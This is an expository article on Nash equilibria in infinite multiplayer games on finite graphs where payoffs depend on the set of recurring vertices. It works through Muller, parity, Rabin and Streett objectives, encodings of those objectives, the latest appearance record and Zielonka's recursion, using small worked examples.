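# Nash equilibria in infinite games on graphs where players rank the sets of recurring states

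## Infinite games on finite graphs: the basic definitions

An infinite game on a graph models parties who act in turn and never stop. It is played on a finite directed graph with a token on one of its vertices. At each step, the player who owns the token's current vertex moves it along an outgoing edge, and this continues forever. In most such games, a player's payoff can depend on any feature of the infinite path that the token traces. *Nash Equilibrium in Generalised Muller Games* (Paul and Simon, 2009) studies a class in which the payoff depends only on the set of vertices that the token visits infinitely often. Each player ranks these sets, and the players' rankings may partly agree. The main questions are whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and how to compute one.

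Infinite games suit systems that are not expected to terminate, such as two programs that share a printer. There is no last move after which to assign scores, and one long wait hardly matters. The designer of each program cares whether it keeps getting the printer. She may also rank the possibilities, with sole use first, sharing second and permanent waiting last. Bruyère's *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs* gives engine controllers, autopilots and medical devices as examples of such reactive systems, which must keep responding to events around them.

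Engineers traditionally model a reactive system as one player and its environment as a single hostile opponent. Bruyère calls this hostility "a bold abstraction of reality", since the environment often consists of several components with their own goals. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, add that treating every component as a competitor rules out cooperation between them. A model with several players, each with a separate ranking, fits better because the designer of one printing program, for example, has no interest in seeing another starve.

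### Arenas, plays and recurring sets

An arena is a finite directed graph with vertex set V and edge set E, in which each vertex belongs to exactly one player and has at least one successor. Requiring a successor is a convenience that removes the need for a rule about stuck tokens (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023, *Games on Graphs*). The requirement loses no generality, because a sink, a vertex whose only outgoing edge leads back to itself, can represent the end of a game.

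A play is an infinite path ρ = ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂… through the arena, and a history is a finite prefix of a play. Players move one at a time, and each sees the whole history before moving. The recurring set of a play, Inf(ρ), consists of the vertices that occur in it infinitely often.

The set Inf(ρ) is never empty. A play has infinitely many positions and the arena has only finitely many vertices, so at least one vertex occurs infinitely often.

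The set Inf(ρ) is also strongly connected, which means that each of its vertices can be reached from each of its vertices along edges that stay inside the set. Only finitely many vertices lie outside Inf(ρ), and each occurs only finitely often, so after some step N the token visits none of them again. (Grädel (2016), in *Logic and Games*, builds his analysis of Muller games on the same observation.) For any u and v in Inf(ρ), the token visits u at some step after N and v at some later step. The play between these two visits is a path from u to v inside Inf(ρ). This also holds when u = v, so a single vertex can be a recurring set only if it has an edge to itself.

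Conversely, if the token can reach a strongly connected set, the players can together move it along a closed route through all the vertices of that set and repeat the route forever. The resulting play is a lasso, a history followed by an endlessly repeated cycle. The possible recurring sets are therefore exactly the strongly connected sets reachable from the starting vertex, and a ranking needs to cover only these.

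The recurring set Inf(ρ) does not record how frequently or in what order the play visits its vertices, or what happened before the play settled down. For example, if one program gets the printer on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its vertex is in the recurring set just as if it had printed every day. A payoff is prefix-independent if changing a finite beginning of the play does not change the payoff. Every payoff that depends only on Inf(ρ) is therefore prefix-independent.

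### A game with four vertices

Paul and Simon illustrate their theory with a small game that their anonymous reviewers suggested. A token starts at vertex 1. Player 1 owns vertex 1 and can move the token "in" to vertex 2 or "out" to the sink 3. Player 2 owns vertex 2 and can move it "in" to vertex 1 or "out" to the sink 4.

Four vertices have fifteen non-empty subsets, but only three of them can recur. The set {1, 2, 3}, for instance, is impossible because no edge leads back from 3. The players therefore rank three outcomes:

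| Recurring set | Plays that produce it | Utility of player 1 | Utility of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | 1 3 3 3…, 1 2 1 3 3 3…, and so on | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 2 1 2 1 2… | 0 | 2 |
| {4} | 1 2 4 4 4…, 1 2 1 2 4 4 4…, and so on | 2 | 1 |

There are infinitely many plays, one for each moment at which a player might leave and one in which nobody does. The payoffs don't depend on when a player leaves. Player 1 wants the back-and-forth to end, preferably by player 2 leaving. Player 2 wants it to go on forever, but if it must end, she would rather leave than have player 1 leave. Both players therefore prefer {4} to {3}, but player 1 ranks {1, 2} last and player 2 ranks it first.

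The same conflict can arise with other kinds of payoff. Bruyère gives an example on a graph of the same shape, where the edges have numerical weights and each player's payoff is the long-run average of her weights. The three outcomes have payoffs (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2), and each player ranks them in the same order as in the table.

### Strategies

A strategy for player i is a function that assigns to every history ending at one of her vertices a successor of that vertex, even if her own earlier choices would have prevented that history. In the four-vertex game, the histories that end at vertex 1 are 1, then 1 2 1, then 1 2 1 2 1 and so on, so a strategy for player 1 amounts to an infinite list of "in" and "out", with one entry for each visit to vertex 1.

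A strategy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current vertex. Each player in the four-vertex game has two memoryless strategies, "always in" and "always out". A finite-memory strategy is one that a finite automaton can compute. The automaton has a finite set M of memory states, one of them initial, an update function g and an output function h. When the token arrives at v and the memory is m, the memory changes to m′ = g(v, m), and if v belongs to the player, she moves to h(v, m′). A strategy with one memory state is memoryless. "In on the first three visits and out ever after" needs a counter with four states. "Out on exactly the visits whose number is prime" is also a strategy, but no finite automaton computes it, because the sequence of choices an automaton makes in this game is eventually periodic.

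A player can need memory to win even in a one-player game. In Grädel's example, the player moves a token between neighbouring vertices on a path of three vertices and wins if the token visits all three infinitely often. A memoryless strategy always moves the token from the middle vertex to the same end, so the token never returns to the other end. Two memory states are enough, because the player only needs to remember which end the token visited last and move it to the other.

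A coin toss at the middle vertex would also work, with probability one. A randomised strategy assigns to each history a probability distribution over the successors, while a pure strategy assigns a single successor. "Strategy" alone means a pure strategy.

### Nash equilibrium

A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) contains one strategy for each player. Once the starting vertex is fixed, a pure profile leaves nothing open and produces exactly one play, its outcome. If uᵢ is the utility that player i attaches to recurring sets, and ρ is the outcome of σ, then σ is a Nash equilibrium when

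uᵢ(Inf(ρ)) ≥ uᵢ(Inf(ρ′))

for every player i and every play ρ′ that results when player i replaces σᵢ by some other strategy and all the others keep theirs. Bruyère compares an equilibrium to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the rest honour it.

The phrase "the others keep theirs" means that the other players keep the same strategies. Their moves may still change, because a strategy is a function of the history and a deviation changes the history. A player who considers deviating must therefore account for every reaction that the others' strategies prescribe.

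Only one of the four memoryless profiles of the four-vertex game is a Nash equilibrium. If both players always choose "in", the token alternates between 1 and 2 forever and player 1 gets 0, but she could get 1 by going out. If player 1 always goes in and player 2 always goes out, the play ends in 4 with payoffs (2, 1), but player 2 could get 2 by staying in. If both always go out, player 1 leaves at once and gets 1, but going in would have earned her 2. The equilibrium is the profile in which player 1 always goes out and player 2 always goes in. Player 1 gets 1, and any deviation would give her 0 or 1. Player 2 gets 0 and cannot change this, since the token never reaches her vertex. Both players would be better off in {4}. An equilibrium that ends in {4} also exists, but player 1 needs memory for it.

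### Zero-sum games and determinacy

Much of the theory of multiplayer games rests on the older theory of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the win/lose version, player 1 wins the plays in a given set, called her objective, and player 2 wins all the others. A family of vertex sets defines a Muller objective, and the player wins a play ρ if its recurring set Inf(ρ) belongs to the family.

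A strategy is winning from a vertex v if the player wins every play from v in which she follows it. The two players cannot both have such a strategy, since both would then win the play that results when each follows their own. In some games, neither player has one. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where every shape loses to some other shape. A game is determined if, from every starting vertex, one of the two players has a winning strategy.

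Neither player has a winning strategy in rock-paper-scissors because the players move at the same time. Grädel gives two constructions of infinite turn-based games that also lack a winning strategy for either player. Both constructions use the axiom of choice, and the objectives are highly irregular sets of plays. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that every turn-based game with a Borel objective is determined. The Borel sets are those that one can build, by complements and countable unions, from sets of plays in which some finite history settles membership.

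Muller objectives lie near the bottom of this hierarchy. If the token visits a vertex v at least n times, finitely many moves are enough to confirm it. The token visits v infinitely often exactly when it visits v at least n times for every n. A Muller objective uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements of the form "the token visits v infinitely often", one for each of the finitely many vertices. Martin's theorem therefore applies to every Muller game.

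*Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) notes that in a two-player win/lose game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the strategy pairs in which one of the strategies is winning. If a pair is an equilibrium, the loser cannot win by switching strategies, so the winner's strategy beats every opposing strategy. Conversely, if one strategy is winning, its owner already wins and the opponent cannot win by deviating, so the pair is an equilibrium. For these games, an equilibrium therefore exists from a given vertex exactly when the game is determined from that vertex. With more players, or more than two levels of success, the two notions are no longer equivalent, and equilibrium becomes the one to look for.

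### From two players to many

Büchi and Landweber settled the two-player case in 1969. From any starting vertex of a finite arena, one of the players has a winning strategy, a result that Horn (2008), in *Explicit Muller Games are PTIME*, calls fundamental. An algorithm can determine which player it is and construct a finite-memory winning strategy for that player. In 2004 Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdzinski, in *On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, studied games with many players who each win or lose and whose goals may overlap. They proved that Nash equilibria exist in turn-based games, even with chance moves, when the goals are ω-regular, a class that includes all Muller objectives. Part of this result was already known. Hansen and Raskin (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, point out that Mertens and Neyman had used Martin's theorem to obtain approximate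 equilibria for all turn-based games with Borel payoffs, and exact ones when the payoffs take only finitely many values. Paul and Simon replaced winning and losing with rankings in 2009. A ranking of recurring sets takes only finitely many values, so the result of Mertens and Neyman already implies that their games have an equilibrium, and Paul and Simon remark that the 2004 argument also carries over. They contributed a different proof that an equilibrium exists, by backward induction on a finite tree.

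## Turning recurring sets into preferences

In a generalised Muller game, each player i has a utility function uᵢ that assigns a natural number to every set of vertices. Paul and Simon start from a total order on the sets and treat the utility function as another way to write that order. The function is slightly more flexible than a strict order because it can assign two sets the same number, making the player indifferent between them.

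Player i likes a play ρ′ at least as much as a play ρ, written ρ ≲ᵢ ρ′, when uᵢ(Inf(ρ)) ≤ uᵢ(Inf(ρ′)). This relation is a total preorder, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive and any two plays are comparable.

When strategies are pure, only the order of the utilities matters. The four-vertex game would have the same pure Nash equilibria if player 1 valued {4} at 1,000 instead of 2. The sizes of the numbers matter only when a player has to compare lotteries over plays.

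Only strongly connected sets can recur, so the values of uᵢ on other sets have no effect. In an arena with n vertices and an edge from every vertex to every vertex, however, all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of vertices can recur.

Because the payoffs are prefix-independent, the game after any history has the same payoffs as a new game starting at the current vertex.

A ranking also splits into win/lose goals. For each number k, a player who aims for utility at least k has the Muller objective given by the family of sets with utility at least k. For player 1 of the four-vertex game, this family is {{3}, {4}} when k = 1 and {{4}} when k = 2. An ordinary Muller objective is a ranking with only two levels, 0 and 1.

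### Win/lose goals as two-level rankings

Researchers usually describe a family of sets using a few standard forms rather than listing its members. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) defines most of these forms side by side. An arena with three vertices a, b and c and all nine possible edges is enough to compare them, because any of the seven non-empty sets of vertices can recur in it.

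A Büchi objective has a target set T, and the player wins if at least one vertex of T recurs. For example, a player whose program must get the printer again and again has a Büchi objective. With a co-Büchi objective, the player instead wins if no vertex of T recurs, which means the token eventually stays out of T forever.

A parity objective assigns a number, called a priority, to each vertex. The player wins if the highest recurring priority is even. If vertices a, b and c have priorities 1, 2 and 3, she wins when b recurs and c does not. Whether a recurs doesn't matter, because b has a higher priority.

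Some authors let the lowest recurring priority decide instead. The two conventions are interchangeable, because replacing each priority p by 2d − p, for a large enough d, reverses the order of the priorities and preserves parity. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) uses the lowest priority and describes Büchi objectives as parity objectives with priorities 0 and 1, and co-Büchi objectives as those with priorities 1 and 2. When the highest priority decides, the target vertices of a Büchi objective get priority 2 and the others get 1. For a co-Büchi objective, the vertices that the player must eventually stop visiting get 1 and the others get 0.

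Rabin and Streett objectives use a list of pairs (Q, R) of vertex sets. A Rabin player wins if, for at least one pair, some vertex of Q recurs and no vertex of R does. A Streett player wins if, for every pair where some vertex of Q recurs, some vertex of R also recurs. If Q stands for requests and R for responses, a Streett objective requires that any kind of request made infinitely often also gets a response infinitely often. With the same pairs, a Streett player wins exactly the plays that a Rabin player loses.

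The table gives the utility of each recurring set under one example of each goal. The Büchi and co-Büchi goals have T = {a}. The Rabin and Streett goals have the pairs ({a}, {b}) and ({b}, {c}).

| Recurring set | Büchi | Co-Büchi | Parity | Rabin | Streett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {c} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
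| {a, c} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No choice of priorities turns the Rabin column into a parity goal. Under a parity goal, the union of two winning sets also wins, because each set's highest priority is even and the union's highest priority is the larger of the two. In the Rabin column, {b} and {a, c} win but their union {a, b, c} loses. Parity goals are special cases of both Rabin and Streett goals, and all three are special cases of Muller goals.

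Alluwaym and colleagues describe another class, which they call 0-2 Muller objectives. For each winning set, either all its subsets or all its supersets must also win. A parity goal with priorities 0, 1 and 2 meets this condition. If the highest recurring priority is 0, it is also 0 in every non-empty subset, and if it is 2, it is also 2 in every superset. The parity goal in the table does not meet the condition, because {a, b} wins while its subset {a} and its superset {a, b, c} both lose. Its losing sets meet the condition instead, which makes it a 1-3 Muller objective.

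### Rankings with more levels

A player's payoff can also be the highest recurring priority itself, rather than depend only on whether that priority is even. Both rankings in the four-vertex game have this form. Player 1's utilities come from assigning priority 0 to vertices 1 and 2, priority 1 to vertex 3 and priority 2 to vertex 4. Player 2's come from assigning priority 2 to vertices 1 and 2, priority 0 to vertex 3 and priority 1 to vertex 4. Such a payoff takes at most as many values as the arena has vertices.

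Bouyer and colleagues obtain this ranking and several others by giving one player a list of Büchi targets T₁, …, Tₘ. Each play then has a vector of m bits, in which bit j is 1 if the play visits Tⱼ infinitely often. A preorder on the vectors ranks the plays. The player may want to visit all the targets infinitely often, or at least one of them, and both are again win/lose goals. She may instead rank plays by the highest index of a target visited infinitely often, which gives the highest-priority payoff.

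Under the counting order, she wants as many recurring targets as possible. Under the lexicographic order, T₁ matters most, and a later target matters only if two plays agree on all the earlier ones. With the targets {a}, {b} and {c}, in that order, the three-vertex arena has these utilities:

| Recurring set | Highest index | Counting | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| {b} | 2 | 1 | 2 |
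| {c} | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, b} | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| {a, c} | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| {b, c} | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| {a, b, c} | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The lexicographic utility is the bit vector read as a binary number. It gives each of the seven sets a different value, and with m targets it can take up to 2ᵐ values.

Under the inclusion order, one play is at least as good as another if it satisfies every target that the other satisfies. This order is not total. For example, the player prefers {a, b} to {a} but cannot compare {a, b} with {c}. No utility function therefore represents her preferences, so the game is not a generalised Muller game.

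All these orders are monotonic, which means that an additional recurring target never makes a play worse. A preference is not monotonic if, for example, the designer of a printing program prefers sole use of the printer to sharing it, and sharing it to waiting forever. Let T₁ be the set of vertices where her program prints and T₂ the set where the rival program prints. She ranks (1, 0) above (1, 1), although more targets recur in the second case, and she ranks (0, 0) and (0, 1) last.

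A Boolean circuit can express such a preference. It takes the bits of two vectors v and w as inputs and outputs 1 if w is at least as good as v. For the printer, it computes

(not v₁) or (w₁ and (v₂ or not w₂)).

If her program does not print forever in the first play, every other play is at least as good. If it does, then for the second play to be at least as good, her program must also print forever there, and the rival may do so only if it already did in the first. Bouyer and colleagues show that a circuit of size at most m·2²ᵐ⁺³ can represent any preorder on m-bit vectors. The counting, lexicographic and inclusion orders need only circuits of polynomial size.

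### Encodings and their sizes

The most direct way to encode a Muller objective is to list its winning sets, but for 30 vertices the list can have more than a billion entries. No encoding is short for every objective. Hunter and Dawar (2008), in *Complexity Bounds for Muller Games*, point out that n vertices have 2 to the power 2ⁿ families of sets, so an encoding that covers all of them must use about 2ⁿ bits for some. A good encoding is therefore one that is short for the objectives people want to write down.

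One such encoding assigns a colour to each vertex and lists the winning sets of colours. If half of the n vertices are red, the rest are blue, and the player wins when only red recurs, this list has one entry, {red}. A list of the winning vertex sets would have 2ⁿᐟ² − 1 entries.

An Emerson-Lei formula combines statements of the form "v recurs" with "and", "or" and "not". Hausmann, Lehaut and Piterman (2023) write all the standard goals this way in *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis*. A Streett goal, for example, is a conjunction of implications, one for each pair. A circuit, unlike a formula, can compute a subexpression once and use it in several places.

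The Zielonka tree records where the result switches between winning and losing as a set shrinks. Its root is the set of all vertices. The children of a node are its largest non-empty subsets with the opposite result, and each branch ends at a node with no such subset. For the Rabin goal in the first table, the root {a, b, c} loses. Its children are the largest winning subsets, {a, b} and {a, c}. Every non-empty subset of {a, b} wins, so that branch stops, while {a, c} has the losing child {c}. To look up a set, one descends from the root as long as some child contains the set, and the last node gives the result. Neither child of the root contains {b, c}, so it loses like the root. For {b}, the descent ends at {a, b}, so {b} wins.

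The same set can appear in many places in the tree. The Zielonka DAG, a directed acyclic graph, merges all nodes with the same set.

The next table compares the sizes of these encodings for four goals on ten vertices. Size is the number of list entries, vertex occurrences in a formula, or nodes. The second and third goals come from Hunter and Dawar, and the first and fourth from Casares and Mascle (2024), *The Complexity of Simplifying ω-Automata through the Alternating Cycle Decomposition*.

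| The player wins if the recurring set | Vertex sets | Colour sets | Formula | Zielonka tree | Zielonka DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is any non-empty set | 1,023 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| has at least two vertices | 1,013 | 1,013 | at most 90 | 11 | 11 |
| contains both vertices of one of five fixed pairs | 781 | 781 | 10 | 33 | 33 |
| has an even number of vertices | 511 | 511 | at most 112 | 6,235,301 | 1,023 |

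Colours do not help with the last three goals, because each vertex needs its own colour. The tree is very small for the first goal and very large for the last, where each set of k vertices has k children. Casares and Mascle prove that this is the worst case, because a tree over m colours has at most m! leaves. They also describe a family of m sets whose tree has 4·3ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 nodes, so even a list of ten sets can have a tree with 78,731 nodes.

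Hunter and Dawar rank the encodings by whether one converts to another in polynomial time. A list of vertex sets converts to colours, colours convert to both formulas and DAGs, and both of those convert to circuits. Most of the reverse conversions can increase the size exponentially. Hunter and Dawar describe the conversion from circuits to formulas as an open problem in circuit complexity.

The encoding affects the complexity of every problem about these games, because complexity measures running time against the length of the input. A procedure that inspects each of the 2ⁿ vertex sets once takes linear time if the input lists all those sets with their utilities, but exponential time if the input is a formula of length n. Horn proved that deciding who wins a two-player Muller game takes polynomial time for explicit lists. Hunter and Dawar showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete for colours,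 formulas, circuits and DAGs, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

One can encode a ranking with k levels as k − 1 families of sets, one for each threshold. This is impractical for a lexicographic order on 30 targets, which can have a billion levels, but the list of targets and the name of the order are enough to specify it. Bouyer and colleagues therefore take these as the input.

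### Payoffs that depend on early events

Some goals depend on more than the recurring set. Suppose player 2 in the four-vertex game only wants the token to reach vertex 2 at least once. She loses the play 1 3 3 3… and wins the play 1 2 1 3 3 3…, but both have the recurring set {3}, so no utility on the recurring sets of this arena can express her goal.

Taking the product of the arena with a deterministic automaton adds the missing information to the vertices. The automaton has a finite set Q of states and an initial state q₀, and it reads the play. When the token arrives at v, the state changes from q to δ(q, v). The product has a vertex (v, q) for each vertex v and state q, and the owner of v owns all its copies. For each edge from v to w and state q, the product has an edge from (v, q) to (w, δ(q, w)). A play that begins at v₀ in the arena begins at (v₀, δ(q₀, v₀)) in the product.

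The automaton gives the players no additional choices, since the history determines its state. Each history of the arena corresponds to exactly one history of the product, so each strategy in one game corresponds to a strategy in the other. If corresponding plays have equal payoffs, the two games have the same equilibria.

Two states are enough to track whether the token has reached a target: "no" until its first visit and "yes" from then on. For player 2's goal, six vertices of the product are reachable. From (1, no), player 1 can move to (3, no), where the token stays forever, or to (2, yes). From (2, yes), player 2 can move to (4, yes) or back to (1, yes), and from there player 1 can move to (3, yes) or (2, yes). The old outcome {3} splits into {(3, no)} and {(3, yes)}. The other possible recurring sets are {(4, yes)} and {(1, yes), (2, yes)}.

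The state never changes back to "no", so all vertices in a recurring set have the same state. Player 2's utility is 1 if that state is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". This turns her reachability goal into a Büchi goal whose target is the set of "yes" vertices. A safety goal, which requires the token never to enter a given set, works the same way with the utilities reversed. Player 2 could also keep her original ranking and use the new information only to break ties.

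The product can be much larger than the arena. An automaton that records which of m targets the token has visited needs 2ᵐ states. If ten players each have one target, the product can be 1,024 times as large as the arena, so it is often better to treat reachability goals directly.

Temporal logic expresses more complicated goals, such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". This goal also depends on early events. If a single request comes at the start and the token then idles forever without a grant, the play violates the formula, but its recurring set is the same as if there had been no request. A Streett goal would not count the violation, because the request does not recur. An automaton with the states "pending" and "clear" solves this. A request changes the state to "pending" and a grant changes it back to "clear", so the formula holds exactly when "clear" recurs.

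Casares and Mascle describe the general method, which goes back to Pnueli and Rosner in 1989. An algorithm translates a formula of linear temporal logic into a deterministic automaton, which is then used to build the game. The translation can require a great deal of computation. Hausmann and colleagues consider specifications that consist of a safety formula of length n and an Emerson-Lei formula of length m about what recurs. Their algorithm takes time 2 to the power O(m · log m · 2ⁿ), which is doubly exponential in n but only singly exponential in m.

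Deterministic Muller automata recognise exactly the ω-regular sets of plays, which include every set that linear temporal logic can define. If a payoff has finitely many values, and the plays with each value form an ω-regular set, then each value has an automaton that recognises its plays. Running these automata in parallel with the game gives a product in which the payoff depends only on the set of states that recur, so it can be written as a utility on recurring sets.

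### Payoffs that no finite product can capture

A finite product has finitely many vertices, so it has finitely many recurring sets and utilities. It therefore cannot represent the preference of a player who wants to reach a target in as few steps as possible, because that player has a different payoff for every number of steps. An automaton can count steps only up to a fixed limit. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2025) handles this preference with an automaton that reads two plays side by side and compares them.

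Mean payoff, the long-run average of numbers on the vertices or edges, is a more surprising failure because it is prefix-independent. For example, if a graph has two vertices a and b, all four possible edges, and the numbers 0 on a and 1 on b, the mean payoff is the share of time that the token spends at b. If the token repeatedly makes k visits to a and then one to b, the average is 1/(k + 1). Each k gives a different payoff, but the recurring set is always {a, b}. A finite product has only finitely many recurring sets, so it cannot distinguish all these payoffs.

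The win/lose version, in which the player wins if the average is at least 1/2, has only two payoffs and still fails. Suppose that some automaton with m states captured it. While the token stays at a, the automaton enters a cycle of length at most m within m steps, so it completes the cycle within 2m steps. In one play, the token alternates forever between 2m visits to a and 2m visits to b. In a second play, each stay at a lasts m! steps longer. Every cycle length up to m divides m!, so the extra steps return the automaton to the same state without visiting any new ones. Both plays therefore have the same recurring set in the product, but the player wins the first, where the average is 1/2, and loses the second, where it is lower.

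Comparing two plays directly does not help with mean payoffs, since Bruyère and Raskin cite a proof by Bansal and colleagues that no finite automaton can make this comparison in general. In particular arenas, a mean payoff can still be a utility on recurring sets. For example, each recurring set in Bruyère's mean-payoff version of the four-vertex game is a single cycle. The token can go round that cycle in only one way, so the set determines the mean payoff.

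## What one player can guarantee against all the others

Each player's utility depends on the set of states that recur. If player i has a strategy that guarantees her at least k whatever the others do, every Nash equilibrium gives her at least k, because otherwise she would gain by switching to that strategy.

### Threshold games and guaranteed values

For a player i and a number k, the threshold game is played on the same arena but has two players, player i and a coalition of everyone else. The coalition moves the token from every vertex that player i does not own. Player i wins a play ρ if uᵢ(Inf(ρ)) ≥ k, and otherwise the coalition wins. The coalition's members ignore their own utilities, so they may choose moves that lower them.

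Player i has a Muller objective in this game, so by the theorem of Büchi and Landweber, either she or the coalition has a finite-memory winning strategy from each vertex. She always wins for k = 0 because utilities are natural numbers, and if she can win for some k, she can win for every smaller k. The guaranteed value valᵢ(v) is the highest k for which she wins from v. The coalition wins from v for valᵢ(v) + 1, so it has a strategy that keeps her from getting more than valᵢ(v). If her ranking has r levels, a binary search finds the value of a vertex by solving about log₂ r threshold games.

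In the four-vertex game, the coalition against each player is just the other player. Player 1 can guarantee utility 1 from vertex 1 by going out to vertex 3. Player 1 can also guarantee this from vertex 2, because player 2 either moves to vertex 4, which gives player 1 more, or returns the token to vertex 1, where player 1 goes out. Player 1 cannot guarantee utility 2, because player 2 can avoid vertex 4 by always choosing "in".

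Player 2 can guarantee nothing from vertex 1, since player 1 can leave the cycle immediately. From vertex 2 she can guarantee 1 by moving to 4. She cannot guarantee 2, because she gets 2 only if the token alternates between vertices 1 and 2 forever, and player 1 can stop the alternation at the next visit to vertex 1. At the sinks, the outcome is fixed.

| Vertex | val₁ | val₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
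| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

Because the payoffs are prefix-independent, valᵢ(v) is the highest value among the successors of v if v belongs to player i, and the lowest otherwise. These equations do not determine the values. For player 1, they would also hold if vertices 1 and 2 both had value 2. Player 1's move in from vertex 1 and player 2's move back would then both seem to preserve the value 2, but if player 1 keeps moving in, she gets 0. An algorithm must therefore consider which vertices recur, to distinguish a payoff that a player can obtain from one that she only postpones.

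### The latest appearance record

Memoryless strategies can fail in a Muller game because they depend only on the current vertex, which does not show which vertices have been recurring. The standard remedy is to add a finite memory that turns the game into a parity game, where whichever player can win has a memoryless winning strategy. That strategy chooses each move from the current vertex and memory state, so it is a finite-memory strategy in the original game.

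McNaughton devised a suitable memory, the latest appearance record or LAR. Gurevich and Harrington later used it to prove that finite memory is enough, according to Horn (2009), in *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*. The record lists the vertices in the order of their last visits, with the most recent at the end, and contains a marker, #. When the token arrives at v, the update has two steps:

1. Take v out of the list and put the marker in the place where v stood.
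2. Add v at the end.

The vertices after the marker form the hit set, which consists of v and every vertex the token has visited since its previous visit to v. At the start, the list can have any order that ends with the starting vertex, with the marker in front.

The table follows the play 1 2 1 2 4 4 4… in the four-vertex game. Its last column is for the parity game described below.

| Token arrives at | Record | Hit set | Priority for player 1, k = 2 |
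|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | # 2 3 4 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 7 |
| 2 | # 3 4 1 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 7 |
| 1 | 3 4 # 2 1 | {1, 2} | 3 |
| 2 | 3 4 # 1 2 | {1, 2} | 3 |
| 4 | 3 # 1 2 4 | {1, 2, 4} | 5 |
| 4, and ever after | 3 1 2 # 4 | {4} | 2 |

The hit set settles on {4}, which is the recurring set. In other plays it keeps changing. On the three-vertex path from Grädel's example, a token that goes back and forth between the ends visits 1 2 3 2 1 2 3 2 and so on. After the first few moves, the hit set is {1, 2, 3} when the token is at either end, and alternates between {2, 3} and {1, 2} when it is at the middle vertex. The recurring set is {1, 2, 3}, the largest of these.

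Grädel proves that this always works. From some step on, the token visits only vertices of Inf(ρ). Once it has visited each of them again, they occupy the end of the list, and the vertices in front of them never move. From then on, every hit set is a subset of Inf(ρ). The token must eventually return to the vertex of Inf(ρ) that is leftmost in the list. When it does, the marker takes that vertex's place and the hit set is all of Inf(ρ). Another vertex is then leftmost, and the same thing happens again. So Inf(ρ) is the hit set infinitely often, and every other hit set that occurs infinitely often is a smaller subset of it.

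In the parity game, a record whose hit set H has h vertices gets priority 2h if uᵢ(H) ≥ k, and 2h − 1 otherwise. The highest recurring priority comes from the largest recurring hit set, which is Inf(ρ), so this priority is even exactly when player i reaches her threshold. In the table, the highest recurring priority is 2, and player 1 gets utility 2. The sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4} count as losses here, but this doesn't affect the result because they cannot recur.

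The records and the moves between them do not depend on i or k, so switching to another player or to the next threshold only requires changing who belongs to the coalition and recomputing the priorities. Paul and Simon build the tree for their backward induction from the same records.

A player can also base a strategy directly on the hit set. In one of Grädel's examples, one player repeatedly chooses a letter, a or b, and the other answers each time with 1 or 2. The second player wins if the highest number that recurs equals how many letters recur. No memoryless strategy wins, because it always gives the same answer to the same letter, and an opponent who knows those answers can choose letters that defeat it. The second player can win by keeping a record of the letters and answering with the size of its hit set, which is 1 if the opponent has repeated the last letter and 2 if he has changed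 it.

The drawback of the LAR is its size. With n vertices, there are n! orders of the list and n places for the marker, which is never at the end because the current vertex follows it. This gives n · n! records, or 96 for four vertices and 36,288,000 for ten. Often a play can reach only a few of them, such as 10 of the 96 in the four-vertex game from the start in the table. If the objective depends on m colours rather than on vertices, the record can list the colours instead, and the parity game has at most n · m! vertices.

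*Playing Muller Games in a Hurry* (Fearnley and Zimmermann, 2010) gives a rule that stops every play of a Muller game on n vertices after at most 3ⁿ moves and declares a winner, without changing which player has a winning strategy. The reduction to parity games gives a limit of n! + 1 moves, which is smaller for six or fewer vertices but larger for seven or more. For ten vertices, the new rule lowers the limit from 3,628,801 moves to 59,049.

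### Zielonka's recursion

Zielonka's algorithm solves a Muller game without building all the records. It works down the Zielonka tree, in which the children of a set are its largest subsets with the opposite winner, and it uses two notions, attractors and traps. The players swap roles from one level of the tree to the next, so it helps to name them. Horn calls them Eve and Adam.

Eve's attractor to a set U is the set of vertices from which she can force the token into U. The computation starts with U and repeatedly adds every vertex of Eve's that has at least one edge into the set and every vertex of Adam's whose edges all lead into it. Hunter and Dawar cite an implementation that takes time proportional to the number of edges. The vertices outside the attractor form a trap for Eve. All edges from her vertices in the trap stay inside, and each of Adam's vertices there has at least one edge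 that stays inside, so the trap is itself an arena.

At each stage, the algorithm has a set X from the tree and an arena whose vertices all lie in X. Suppose that Eve wins if the recurring set is X. (If Adam wins, exchange the names.)

1. If X has no children, Eve wins every play, and this stage is complete.
2. Otherwise, take a child Y of X. Compute Eve's attractor to the vertices outside Y and remove it from the arena. What remains is a trap for Eve, and all its vertices lie in Y.
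3. Solve the game on this trap with the same algorithm, using Y in place of X.
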